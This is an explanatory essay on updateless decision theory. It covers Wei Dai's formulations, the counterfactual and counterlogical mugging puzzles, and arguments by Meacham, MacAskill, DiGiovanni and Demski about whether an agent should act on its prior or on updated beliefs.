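# Updateless decision theory and goals that are not about the physical world

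## How an updateless agent chooses, and what its goals can be about

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent decides how it will respond to each possible observation before it observes anything, and then keeps to that plan. In most theories of choice, the agent observes first, discards the possibilities that its evidence excludes, and does whatever is best given the rest. The two procedures lead to the same action in everyday cases. When they lead to different actions, the updateless agent may act for the sake of worlds it knows are not real, and it becomes hard to say what its goals are about.

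Suppose someone leaving home has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She owns a fairly reliable barometer, and before reading it she assigns probability 0.3 to rain with a low reading, 0.1 to rain with a high reading, 0.1 to dry weather with a low reading and 0.5 to dry weather with a high reading. These probabilities are her prior, and the reading is her observation. Utility is a number for how good she considers an outcome. She gives 10 to a dry day without the umbrella, 6 to any day spent carrying it and 0 to getting soaked. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. With two readings and two actions, she has four possible policies.

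| On a low reading | On a high reading | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| take it | take it | 6.0 |
| leave it | leave it | 6.0 |
| take it | leave it | 7.4 |
| leave it | take it | 4.6 |

If she is updateless, she compares the four rows by her prior and picks the one worth 7.4. When she reads the barometer, she follows that row's entry for the reading. If she is updateful, she reads the barometer first and then compares her options. If the reading is low, she drops the two worlds with a high reading and rescales the probabilities of the others from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. This is updating. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, against 6 for taking it, so she takes it. If the reading is high, the same calculation gives a one in six chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella is then worth about 8.3, against 6 for taking it, so she leaves it. She therefore acts the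 same way here whether she is updateless or updateful.

### Dai's post and its correction

Updateless decision theory was developed on LessWrong, an internet forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the counterfactual mugging puzzle on 19 March of that year, and on 13 August Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which describes the theory but does not yet use its name. Yudkowsky was preparing his own Timeless Decision Theory but seemed in no hurry to publish it, so Dai combined the ideas then circulating on the forum, with a few additions, into an alternative.

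These writers were bothered by dynamic inconsistency in existing theories. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit itself early, it would strictly prefer a different action from the one it will later choose. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, explains that the two leading theories both have this defect in some cases. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory judges it by what one should expect on learning that one had taken it. Both use the beliefs the agent holds after observing.

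Dai takes the standpoint of a decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X and must return an output Y. X is a string of bits that holds all of the algorithm's memories and sensory data. If S returns Y on X, every program that calls S on X will receive Y and continue from there. The choice also has consequences for programs that never call S but call another subroutine with logically equivalent behaviour. An agent with preferences about how certain programs run can therefore satisfy them by choosing what S returns.

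Nothing in this procedure corresponds to updating. Some of the programs may never call S on X, and may not depend on its answer in any other way. The agent can ignore those when it considers X, since its answer makes no difference to them, but it need not set their probability to zero and rescale the others. In the notation of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, slightly simplified, an agent that observes o picks

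a* = the action a that maximises E_p[u | π(o) = a],

where u is utility, π is the agent's own policy, and the expectation E_p uses the prior p and never a revised version of it.

This is UDT 1.0, and Dai soon found a fault in it. In LessWrong's version of the problem, an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to its counterpart choosing $10. Asking for $10 is then worth 10q and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so the agent asks for $10 if q is above two thirds. Its counterpart, reasoning from the same prior, may do the same. Each choice is then the best reply to the other, but the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20. Demski and colleagues get the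 same result without a second possible world, in a problem that asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first press.

Dai's remedy, in a follow-up post of 19 February 2010 entitled *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, was to choose all the entries of the policy together:

π* = the policy π that maximises E_p[u | the agent's policy is π].

This is UDT 1.1, which is what people now usually mean by updateless choice. The agent picks the policy with the highest prior expected utility, then does what that policy prescribes for whatever it observes. In the coin problem, asking for $20 on both sides yields $20, asking for $10 on both yields $10, and a mixed policy yields nothing, so the agent always gets the $20. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a practical difference between the two versions, which is that a UDT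 1.1 agent can do its whole calculation before any input arrives and then needs only to remember the answer. Such an agent is hopelessly impractical to build, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. Demski and colleagues agree, so they have more hope for the older version, with added assumptions that rule out coordination failures.

Calculating the expectation raises another difficulty, because the agent has to work out what would happen if it followed each of many policies, although it is a definite algorithm and will follow only one. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes a procedure that runs through the outcomes from best to worst and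 looks for an action with a proof that taking it yields that outcome. Suppose the procedure has to evaluate an agent that always plays Low, the worst of three actions. One can prove that this agent does not play Med. Since a false premise implies anything, one can also prove that if the agent plays Med it gets the top prize, which in fact goes with High. The procedure may then report Med as the best action. This problem disappears when the procedure evaluates itself, but Soares and Fallenstein knew of no method that works in general. The arguments below assume that the agent has some sensible way to work out what would happen under policies it will not follow.

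The same paper helps to separate two ideas that Dai's design combines. Two identical programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a program treats its opponent's chance of cooperating as a fixed number r, its expected payoff is 2r from cooperating and 2r + 1 from defecting, so it defects. If it instead applies the first idea, that it is choosing the output of an algorithm wherever the algorithm runs, then both moves must match, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. The example doesn't involve the second idea, updatelessness, because neither program has observed anything on which it could update. An agent could accept the whole argument and still drop worlds that its evidence rules out.

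### Preferences about programs

An agent with preferences about how programs run can also care about the physical universe. Dai says it can regard the universe as one more program, or more generally as a mathematical object, that contains S as a subroutine. Preferences about the universe then become preferences about how that program runs. He says that how to translate them faithfully is a second major open problem.

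An agent will usually be unsure which program its universe is, so it needs preferences about every candidate. Dai notes that if what the agent wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over programs and a utility function for each program can represent its preferences. In the general case, the utility function must take as its argument the whole list of execution histories ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, one for each program.

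Nothing in the formalism marks one of these programs as the real, physical world. McAllister's stripped-down statement lists everything one must specify to get a UDT 1.0 agent: the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a sequence of programs, the histories that each program might produce, a utility function on sequences of histories, and a function that gives the probability of each such sequence for a given input and output. One can read the weight on a program either as the probability that it is our universe or as a "caring measure", meaning how much the agent cares about that program, and every calculation comes out the same.

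Dai saw this and welcomed it. His last example is the Level IV multiverse of the physicist Max Tegmark, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent built for it would have preferences over all of mathematics and would try to optimise the parts that it can reason about and that depend logically on its decisions. Dai proposes making this the default, both because Tegmark might be right and because people might "have direct preferences on mathematical structures", in which case the structures need not exist physically.

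Dai's definition permits goals that are not about the physical world but does not require them. An agent whose utility depends only on the history of a single program, the one that describes our universe, also meets the definition. The list of programs and the utility function that somebody writes down determine what an updateless agent's goal is about, and the decision rule does not limit either.

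### When the best policy coincides with updating

The woman with the umbrella would make the same choice whether or not she updated. This agreement holds under a precise condition.

Divide the prior into hypotheses. Each hypothesis h has a weight p(h), an observation o_h that the agent makes if h is true, and a utility function u_h. Suppose that u_h depends on one thing only, the action that the agent takes on observing o_h, and that neither p(h) nor o_h depends on the policy. Then the prior expected utility of a policy π is

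EU(π) = Σ_h p(h) · u_h(π(o_h)).

Several hypotheses may lead to the same observation. Collecting the terms by observation gives

EU(π) = Σ_o [ Σ_{h with o_h = o} p(h) · u_h(π(o)) ].

Each bracket now contains only one entry of the policy, the action π(o), and no entry appears in more than one bracket. Since the agent can choose each entry independently, it maximizes the total by maximizing each bracket separately. For a given o, it chooses the action a that maximizes Σ p(h) · u_h(a), summed over only the hypotheses under which the agent observes o.

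An updateful agent that has observed o makes nearly the same calculation. It keeps the same hypotheses and divides their weights by P(o), the sum of those weights, so that they again add up to one. Dividing every option's score by the same positive number doesn't change which option scores highest. So for each observation that the prior allows, the best policy prescribes an action that is also best after updating. In the umbrella case, the total of 7.4 splits into 2.4 for the low reading and 5.0 for the high one. Dividing these by the readings' prior probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, gives the 6 and 8.3 that she computed after looking.

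The same holds when the agent makes several observations, as long as the utility is a sum of terms that each involve one answer. In Dai's example "Return of Bayes", an agent states the probability of red before each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls. It collects a logarithmic score, a reward that is highest on average for honest probabilities. The prior covers all the orders in which the balls might come out. The answer that the agent gives after seeing one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. In four ninths of those the next ball is also red, so the best answer is 4/9. Bayesian reasoning gives the same figure, but the agent reaches it without discarding the orders that begin with white.

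A copy of the agent, or a predictor who has studied it, may exist under h and respond to what the agent does on o_h. The effects of that response are part of u_h(π(o_h)), so the sum still splits. The two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfy the condition. The condition fails when the utility under one hypothesis depends on what the agent does on an observation that belongs to another.

### How the sum fails to split

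The utility under h may also depend on a second entry of the policy, the action the agent takes on observing o_k, which it would observe if a rival hypothesis k were true. The term for h then becomes p(h) · u_h(π(o_h), π(o_k)). An agent that observes o_k and updates will drop this term, because o_k rules out h. An updateless agent keeps the term at its original weight, p(h), and weighs its action's effect on utility under h against its effect on utility under k. Such a term might appear for two quite different reasons.

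One is that events in the world of h depend on what the agent would do in the world of k. In an example from LessWrong, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she loses 10 from a theft and a further 20 from retaliating. She thinks it 5% likely that Bob steals whatever she does, 45% likely that he steals only if he foresees that she will let it pass, and 50% likely that he never steals. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 if her policy is to retaliate and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it is to let thefts pass, so retaliation is better by the prior. Yet once a theft has happened, retaliating loses her 20 and recovers nothing, so if she updates she will let it pass, and a Bob who can foresee that will steal from her. The benefit of retaliating as a policy lies in the world where Bob is deterred. Alice sees no theft in that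 world because of what she would do if she saw one. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, with a coin and a reliable predictor in place of Bob.

The other reason is that h can assign value to what the agent does in the world of k, even if nothing in the world of h responds to it. Suppose an agent puts weight 0.6 on goal A being its own and 0.4 on goal B, and will make an observation that settles which it is. Goal B gives one point for doing y on the observation that confirms B, and no points for anything else. Goal A gives one point for doing x on each of the two possible observations, including the one that confirms B. If the agent observes that B is its goal, it still does x, because by its prior x is worth 0.6 here and y is worth 0.4. Demski calls a hypothesis like A a "nosy neighbor"; we can use "nosy hypothesis" as the general term.

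Dai's general form defines utility over whole lists of histories, so it allows interactions between worlds that no set of weights could express. Suppose an agent wants a certain poem to exist in at least one of two worlds. It gains one point if it succeeds and loses 0.3 points for each world in which it writes the poem. It scores 0.7 if it writes the poem in one world, 0.4 if it writes it in both, and 0 if it writes it in neither. Whether the poem is worth writing in one world therefore depends on whether the agent writes it in the other. If the agent discards the other world, it has no utility function for the remaining one alone.

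Alice's deterrence and the nosy goal look alike in the algebra because, in each, an action taken on one observation counts toward the score of a hypothesis that the observation excludes. They differ in interpretation. Alice wants only her own property, and her policy affects the other world because Bob can predict her. The agent with the nosy goal has no influence on the world where A is true and needs none, since goal A covers what happens in the world where B is true. Thinking that Alice should retaliate therefore doesn't commit someone to thinking that the other agent should do x.

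### Three ways for a goal to part from physical reality

People who worry that updateless agents have goals about something other than the real world may mean any of three things, and each has different arguments for and against it.

An agent's goal may concern counterfactual worlds, which its prior allowed but its observations have since ruled out. The things it values there may be ordinary, such as money in a world where a coin landed the other way. Updating on the observations removes such a goal, or at least its influence on action.

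A goal may also concern abstract worlds. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells whose states change step by step according to a fixed rule, and its history is a mathematical fact whether or not any computer computes it. An agent might want that history to contain some pattern. It could update on everything it saw and still have this goal, because no barometer reading is evidence against a mathematical structure. But the goal can affect what the agent does only if the structure depends logically on the agent's choices, for instance because it contains the agent's algorithm.

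The remaining possibility is that a goal rests on a prior over values that evidence does not shift. Every candidate goal may then be about physical things, yet the prior still fixes the balance between them, however much the agent learns about which one is right. The splitting result limits how much this can affect behaviour. If each candidate scores only what the agent does in the world where that candidate is correct, the agent will act as though it had updated. The frozen weights show in its behaviour only if there is a nosy hypothesis, as when the agent above kept serving A even though it knew that its goal was B.

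## Paying because a coin could have landed the other way

The best-known example of an updateless agent acting for a world it knows is not real comes from Vladimir Nesov's short March 2009 post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega is a predictor that never lies and can work out what a person would have decided in a situation that never arose. It tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

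Nesov adds conditions that remove the usual reasons to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't be paying to get better offers later. The coin is deterministic, so even if quantum mechanics splits the universe into many branches, the coin landed heads in almost none of them. Your decision affects nothing else in reality. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay, but an updateless agent pays.

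Suppose the agent values only money, and let h be the weight its prior gives to heads. Then

EU(pay on tails) = h × 10,000 − (1 − h) × 100,

and refusing is worth 0. With a fair coin, paying is worth 5,000 − 50 = $4,950. It remains the better policy as long as 10,100h is more than 100, that is, as long as h is above 1/101, or just under one percent.

This sum can't be maximized one world at a time, because what the agent does on seeing tails determines its payoff in both worlds. After seeing tails, an updateful agent compares only losing $100 with losing nothing.

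### What the agent knows when it pays

The updateless agent is not confused about the coin. Suppose a bookmaker, who makes no predictions and approaches only people who have seen tails, offers it a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $1,000 if it landed heads. The agent accepts, as anyone certain of tails would, because accepting on tails gains $1 in the tails world and costs nothing in the heads world, where nobody offers the bet.

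When an updateless agent pays Omega, it knows that the coin landed tails, that the $100 is gone and that nobody will ever receive the $10,000. In its calculation, it multiplies the $10,000 by one half because that was the weight of heads before the toss, even though its present degree of belief in heads is zero. This weight can also be read as a caring measure.

The agent also responds to what it sees. Suppose it could hand Omega $100 after heads too, for nothing in return. It would then have four policies to choose from.

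| On tails | On heads | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| pay $100 | keep everything | $4,950 |
| pay $100 | pay $100 | $4,900 |
| refuse | keep everything | $0 |
| refuse | pay $100 | −$50 |

The best policy is to pay on tails and collect on heads. An agent that ignored the coin could expect at most $4,900. Nesov made a related point when a reader worried about handing money to anyone with a similar story. The policy is to pay only in the situation he described, so the agent can refuse in any other.

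### The argument from precommitment

Nesov observes that if you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and you refuse. On tails you would then pay Omega to avoid the larger loss, and Omega, foreseeing this, would reward you on heads. Before the toss, such a contract is worth up to $4,950 to you. In the actual puzzle, you hear of the game too late to sign anything. The argument for paying anyway is that if you would have bound yourself to pay, and you can pay without being bound, you have the same reason to pay now.

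A reader of the post put it in terms of character. If the coin had landed heads and Omega told you that you get nothing because it simulated you and you refused to pay, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails.

Another reader offered a version without a predictor. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, at $100 each, and your friend Bob buys one for you while you are out. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several people thought they would owe him the money, even though they would be paying for a ticket they knew was worthless. Others replied that you have a friendship with Bob to look after, and that he might have given you a winning ticket even if he expected you not to repay him for a losing one. These differences matter because repaying Bob can benefit you in the actual world.

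The argument from precommitment also works for a causal decision theorist only if he can bind himself before Omega makes its prediction, because binding himself later can't cause Omega to reward him. Christopher Meacham makes this point about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if she expects you to leave a second box alone. If she makes her prediction before a causal decision theorist is born, he will take both boxes even if he can bind himself to take only one. Likewise, if Omega predicted a causal agent's response before the agent was born, the agent would see no benefit in a contract to pay.

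### Resolute choice and Meacham's proposal

Philosophers discussed agents who stand by earlier plans well before Nesov's post. Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends what he calls resolute choice. A myopic chooser ignores that she may later prefer to abandon her plan. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and adopts only plans that she will still want to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out because she adopted it. If Omega described the game before the toss, a sophisticated chooser would look for a contract that binds her to pay, while a resolute chooser would decide to pay on tails and then do so.

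Resolute choice does not straightforwardly cover the puzzle as Nesov wrote it, since you first hear of the game after the toss and have no plan to honour. One could extend the idea to plans you would have made had you thought of the matter, which would bring it close to a proposal in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Meacham's draft, dated 20 May 2009, predates Dai's post by almost three months.

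Meacham argues against Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who hold that a decision theory is not at fault when its followers do badly only because they can't bind themselves. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time. She gains utility equal to the size of each piece she eats, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. For each piece, accepting it makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. So she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she would do well.

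To say that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself, Meacham replies, is only to say that she would be fine in some other situation. Omniscience would help her too, and nobody excuses a decision theory's bad results on the ground that they befall only people who aren't omniscient. The excuse would work if every rule led unbound agents to disaster. He shows that some do not, by constructing one. A comprehensive strategy, in his terms, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her current degrees of belief, her utilities and the acts open to her. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy CS is

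CoEU(CS) = Σ_i ic(w_i : CS) · iu(w_i),

where iu is her initial utility function and ic(w_i : CS) is her initial degree of belief in world w_i on the supposition that she follows CS. One can read "on the supposition" causally or evidentially. She should perform whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation.

This rule is close to updateless choice, but without Dai's idea that the agent chooses the output of an algorithm. Under its evidential form, you pay Omega. Meacham notes that, unlike McClennen's rule, it requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. It also takes account of learning, since the strategy assigns different acts to different states of belief. The best strategy assigns the act of paying to someone who is certain of tails and is asked for $100.

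Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current beliefs, not her initial ones. He replied that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. If it means what the cohesive theory prescribes, the agent already complies. He thinks we should choose the theory that gives the intuitively correct verdicts. That test helps him with Eve, but it can't settle the counterfactual mugging, because people have conflicting intuitions about it.

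His rule has odd results of its own. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she would do better to stay at home. An updateless agent can make the same mistake if it evaluates policies by wrongly assuming that it will follow them.

### The case for keeping the money

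On tails, you know for certain that paying will leave you $100 poorer than refusing. In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) treats as a basic constraint that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the better one. He calls this Guaranteed Payoffs, and objects that functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, violates it. Paying Omega violates it too. A defender of paying can answer that a good gambling strategy also loses sometimes, and nobody abandons it for that reason. But a gambler bets before knowing the result, whereas you would be paying for a bet you know has lost.

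Omega could ask for much more than $100, because the calculation sets no limit on what Omega can ask for, provided the prize on heads is large enough. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader imagined Omega asking you to murder 15 people because, had the coin landed differently, it would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence. Some readers said they would do it. Others thought that anyone who seemed to be facing such an offer should conclude that they had gone mad. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't address what to do if Omega really is there and is honest.

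Anthony DiGiovanni gives a more careful defence of refusing to pay in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), a post mainly about bets made by people who are unsure where or when they are. He accepts that an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance before the toss, but thinks an agent "born into" the problem, with no earlier chance to commit, should keep its money. He sees no inconsistency in this, because an agent should always take the best action available to it, and committing is possible only before the toss. He sees no motivation for deciding afterwards as if the toss hadn't happened yet, and he says the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

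Bermúdez (2010) finds a similar difficulty in resolute choice. He argues that it looks compelling from one perspective but would have to guide action from another. Before the toss, you can see why it would be good to be someone who pays, but you are asked for the money afterwards, when you can see that paying gets you nothing.

One can agree with both sides by holding that they answer different questions. Abram Demski attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations. On this view, updateless decision theory identifies the best policy, while causal and evidential decision theory identify the best action at a given moment. Demski compares this with MacAskill's claim that defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. In Omega's case, the view implies that you should be a person who pays,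 even though the right action on tails is to refuse.

### Demski's reply

Demski argues against this reconciliation in *Coherent Care*. He wrote the essay after *Understanding Trust*, his March 2025 paper with colleagues, while preparing another theorem about when agents keep their own decision rule. He claims that people who see nothing in updateless decision theory are missing something, but he doesn't claim that the theory is perfect, and he tries to leave room for some kinds of updating.

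People who regard decision theory as a source of advice usually picture a decision problem as a person with certain beliefs, utilities and available actions. Demski calls this a decision-point. He thinks we also need an account of how the agent came to be there.

His example is the Smoking Lesion, in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself does no harm. The case is supposed to show the merits of causal decision theory, which tells people who enjoy smoking to smoke. But if you know that you follow causal decision theory, you already know that you will smoke whether or not you have the lesion, so the statistics linking the lesion to smoking can't apply to you. If people in general are like you, the statistics can't apply to anyone. This problem appears only when you try to put an agent that follows causal decision theory into the story. The decision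 point looks faultless on its own, because your beliefs there obey all the axioms of probability.

Demski therefore takes the standpoint of a designer. A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action. A decision problem is a function, possibly random, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, along with a utility that measures how well the procedure did. The problem can call the procedure any number of times, at different decision-points, but has no access to its code. Written this way, the counterfactual mugging calls the procedure at the same decision-point whichever way the coin lands.

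| Coin | Where the procedure is consulted | Result if it pays | Result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| tails | in the agent, when Omega asks for $100 | −$100 | $0 |
| heads | in Omega's prediction of what the agent would do on tails | $10,000 | $0 |

Demski then needs a condition that separates fair tests from unfair ones. It would be unfair to give an agent a wrong description of a problem and then blame it for choosing badly. A problem is observation-calibrated for a procedure if each consultation comes with an observation, and the probabilities given to the procedure are the true probabilities conditional on that observation when that same procedure is in the problem. The Smoking Lesion fails this condition for causal decision theory. The counterfactual mugging meets it because the procedure observes "tails" and is given a probability of one for tails, which is the true probability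 given that observation.

If we accept this condition and judge procedures by their average results, a procedure that pays scores $4,950 and one that refuses scores nothing. Demski concludes that the two sides are proposing procedures for the same problem, rather than answering different questions, and that paying is the better procedure.

The conclusion depends on both assumptions. Observation calibration allows Omega, after heads, to consult a procedure that is wrongly certain of tails. Demski considers an alternative, subjective-state calibration, which forbids this by requiring the agent's beliefs to match how often those beliefs occur in each kind of world, including inside Omega's predictions. If Omega simulates the agent once, and only after heads, an agent that seems to see tails is as likely to be the simulated one as the real one, so it should give each possibility a probability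 of one half. Paying is then worth $4,950 by its updated beliefs, as long as the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. So an updateful agent also pays, but only because we have changed what it knows. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, including ones with powerful predictors, though he says he might be persuaded that the two conditions are equally general.

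An older objection to requiring calibration at all comes from David Lewis, a leading defender of causal decision theory, who thought the theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational and may not know themselves well. Demski regards this as a concern for people who advise agents, not for those who design them, since a designer doesn't put flaws into an agent on purpose. He admits that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and that a more realistic treatment would have to examine what they can learn.

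Someone who shares Herrmann's view could accept all of this and still reject the second assumption. The average covers both heads and tails, and the two sides disagree about whether heads should count once the coin has landed tails. Demski defines what it means for one procedure to do better than another, but his definitions don't show that an agent who has seen tails must choose by that standard.

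### One agent at odds with itself

Demski also gives an argument that does not rely on averages, starting from what leads us to call something an agent. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and the heart pumps blood. An animal's parts serve related purposes and mostly do not work against each other, and the same should be true of an agent's decisions. If good advice serves the purposes of the person who receives it, it shouldn't set one of her decisions against another. The view that you should be someone who pays, but should refuse when asked, does set your decisions against each other, because before the toss you would spend money to stop yourself from doing what you will later call right.

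Demski suggests that one way to make the principle precise is to require that no alternative be better from the standpoint of one of the agent's decision-points and no worse from any other. Economists apply the same condition, Pareto-optimality, to groups of people. It rules out always refusing in a symmetric version of the puzzle, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. If you always pay, you end up with $9,900, and if you always refuse, you get nothing. An agent that updates still refuses whichever way the coin lands, because it treats what it would have done on the other side as fixed.

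In Nesov's original version, the requirement doesn't settle whether to pay, because refusing is better for you on tails. Demski accepts this consequence. He sketches a view in which an agent's uncertainty about what it ought to care about divides the possible worlds into groups. The agent must choose a policy that could not be improved for one group without making another worse off. If all the worlds belong to one group, the agent behaves as an ordinary updateless agent and pays. If heads and tails fall into separate groups, it may refuse, because it wants its utility in the real world and treats the coin's result as part of what determines its values. If the division is fine enough, the agent becomes fully updateful. Demski says he has not worked this picture out completely. It lets an agent refuse Omega without making decisions that work against each other, but it requires treating an ordinary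 fact about a coin as a fact about what matters.

### Where the prior comes from

Demski concedes that, even if his argument succeeds, updateless decision theory defines the best procedure for any given observation-calibrated problem but no single procedure that is best for all of them. The agent gets only its present beliefs from the problem, so it has to supply the prior itself. Causal and evidential decision theory need no prior beyond those beliefs, although the causal theory also needs information about what causes what.

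In the counterfactual mugging, the gap is easy to miss because Omega tells you that the coin was fair. You would be just as certain that it landed tails if the chance of heads had been one in 200, but then the policy of paying would have lost $49.50 on average. To know which policy is best, an agent needs the probability of heads before the toss, and in most situations nobody tells the agent what it was.

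A commenter, Caspian, illustrated the difficulty with a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose that a box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, who plays Nesov's game. Paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If Omega steps out with a coin showing tails, you know that you haven't met No-mega, but an updateless agent still gives that possibility its original probability. Another reader replied that a being who rewards payers is just as easy to imagine and would cancel No-mega out, which is true if the prior gives the two beings equal weight.

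Demski thinks the drawback is small if one's idea of an agent already includes a prior, as most Bayesian theories of agents do. It is larger if the agent's concepts change as it learns, since its early prior may then be unable to describe what it later encounters. One remedy he mentions is for the agent to keep a prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both. He also thinks a central question for the theory is what a prior is in real life, and in particular which mathematical truths it should already contain.

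## Paying because a digit of π could have been different

Nesov's follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaced the coin with a digit of π. Omega says it has just calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which is 8, and because 8 is even, it asks you for $100. The rules are the same as in the coin game, with an odd digit in place of heads. This variant is now called counterlogical mugging.

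A fair coin can land heads without violating the laws of physics or arithmetic, but the digit can't be odd. Its value follows from the definition of π, so any full description of a world where it is odd contains a contradiction. If you pay, you give up $100 for the sake of a world that could never have existed.

Yet before doing the calculation, most people would give even odds on the digit. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about a mathematical fact that is already settled but that the agent hasn't computed. Standard probability theory doesn't allow it, since an agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) points out that mathematicians still reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. *Toward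 Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reported that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed yet. Researchers have since devised logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved statements and improve them over time.

The mugging requires only one such probability, the one that the agent's prior gives to an odd digit. As with the coin, the agent pays if this probability is above 1/101.

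### Two agents and two priors

In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), the LessWrong contributor cousin_it contrasts an agent that can't compute the digit with one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1.

| What the prior contains | Weight of an odd digit | Value of paying | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| not the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 | pay |
| the digit | 0 | −$100 | refuse |

Both agents are updateless. The one that refuses does so without updating on anything, because its prior never gave any weight to an odd digit. The one that pays will still pay if it later computes the digit and gets 8, because its policy treats the result of a computation as another input and assigns paying to that input.

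An agent whose prior contained all of mathematics would refuse every mugging of this kind, while one whose prior contained very little of it might pay for absurd reasons. One reader asked Nesov whether he would also hand over $100 if Omega replaced the digit of π with the number 0 and asked for the money because 0 is even.

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), cousin_it gives an argument against an agent simply using the best mathematics it has when Omega arrives. Suppose an artificial agent that can't compute the millionth digit of π has to write a program that will face Omega in its place. The program will have plenty of computing power, and its wins and losses will go to the agent. The agent only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the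 agent considers both equally likely, it accepts the bet, so it writes a program that will pay despite having a proof that the digit is even.

If the program instead relied on its own mathematics, its author would wish it had written a different program. An agent that will learn the digit later is in the same position as the author, with its future self in place of the program. To avoid the conflict, it seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a measure of how much it cares about worlds with different mathematics, and it must keep this prior however much it learns. cousin_it found the conclusion startling because an agent would have to make sacrifices for copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

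One commenter replied that seeing a coin shows the agent where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas learning the digit shows it which worlds belong in the collection. The agent then has reason to value its whole strategy differently, much as it would if it learned something new about its own goals. The commenter did not know how to balance the earlier valuation against the later one but leaned towards refusing to pay. There is also a practical difficulty. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and an agent can list the two sides of a coin more easily than theorems it has not thought of.

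### What Omega has to work out

An agent able to compute the digit might hope to beat both agents in the table by paying only if the digit is odd. Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so this agent would never lose anything. When the digit is odd, Omega has to predict whether the agent would pay. If Omega did this by running the agent's program, the program would compute the digit, find it odd and pay, so Omega would reward the agent.

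Nesov's account of the prediction rules this out. He takes the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and imagines a program that pays if a test for oddness returns "true". To find out what the program would do if the digit were even, Omega replaces the test with the answer "false" and runs the program. The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing.

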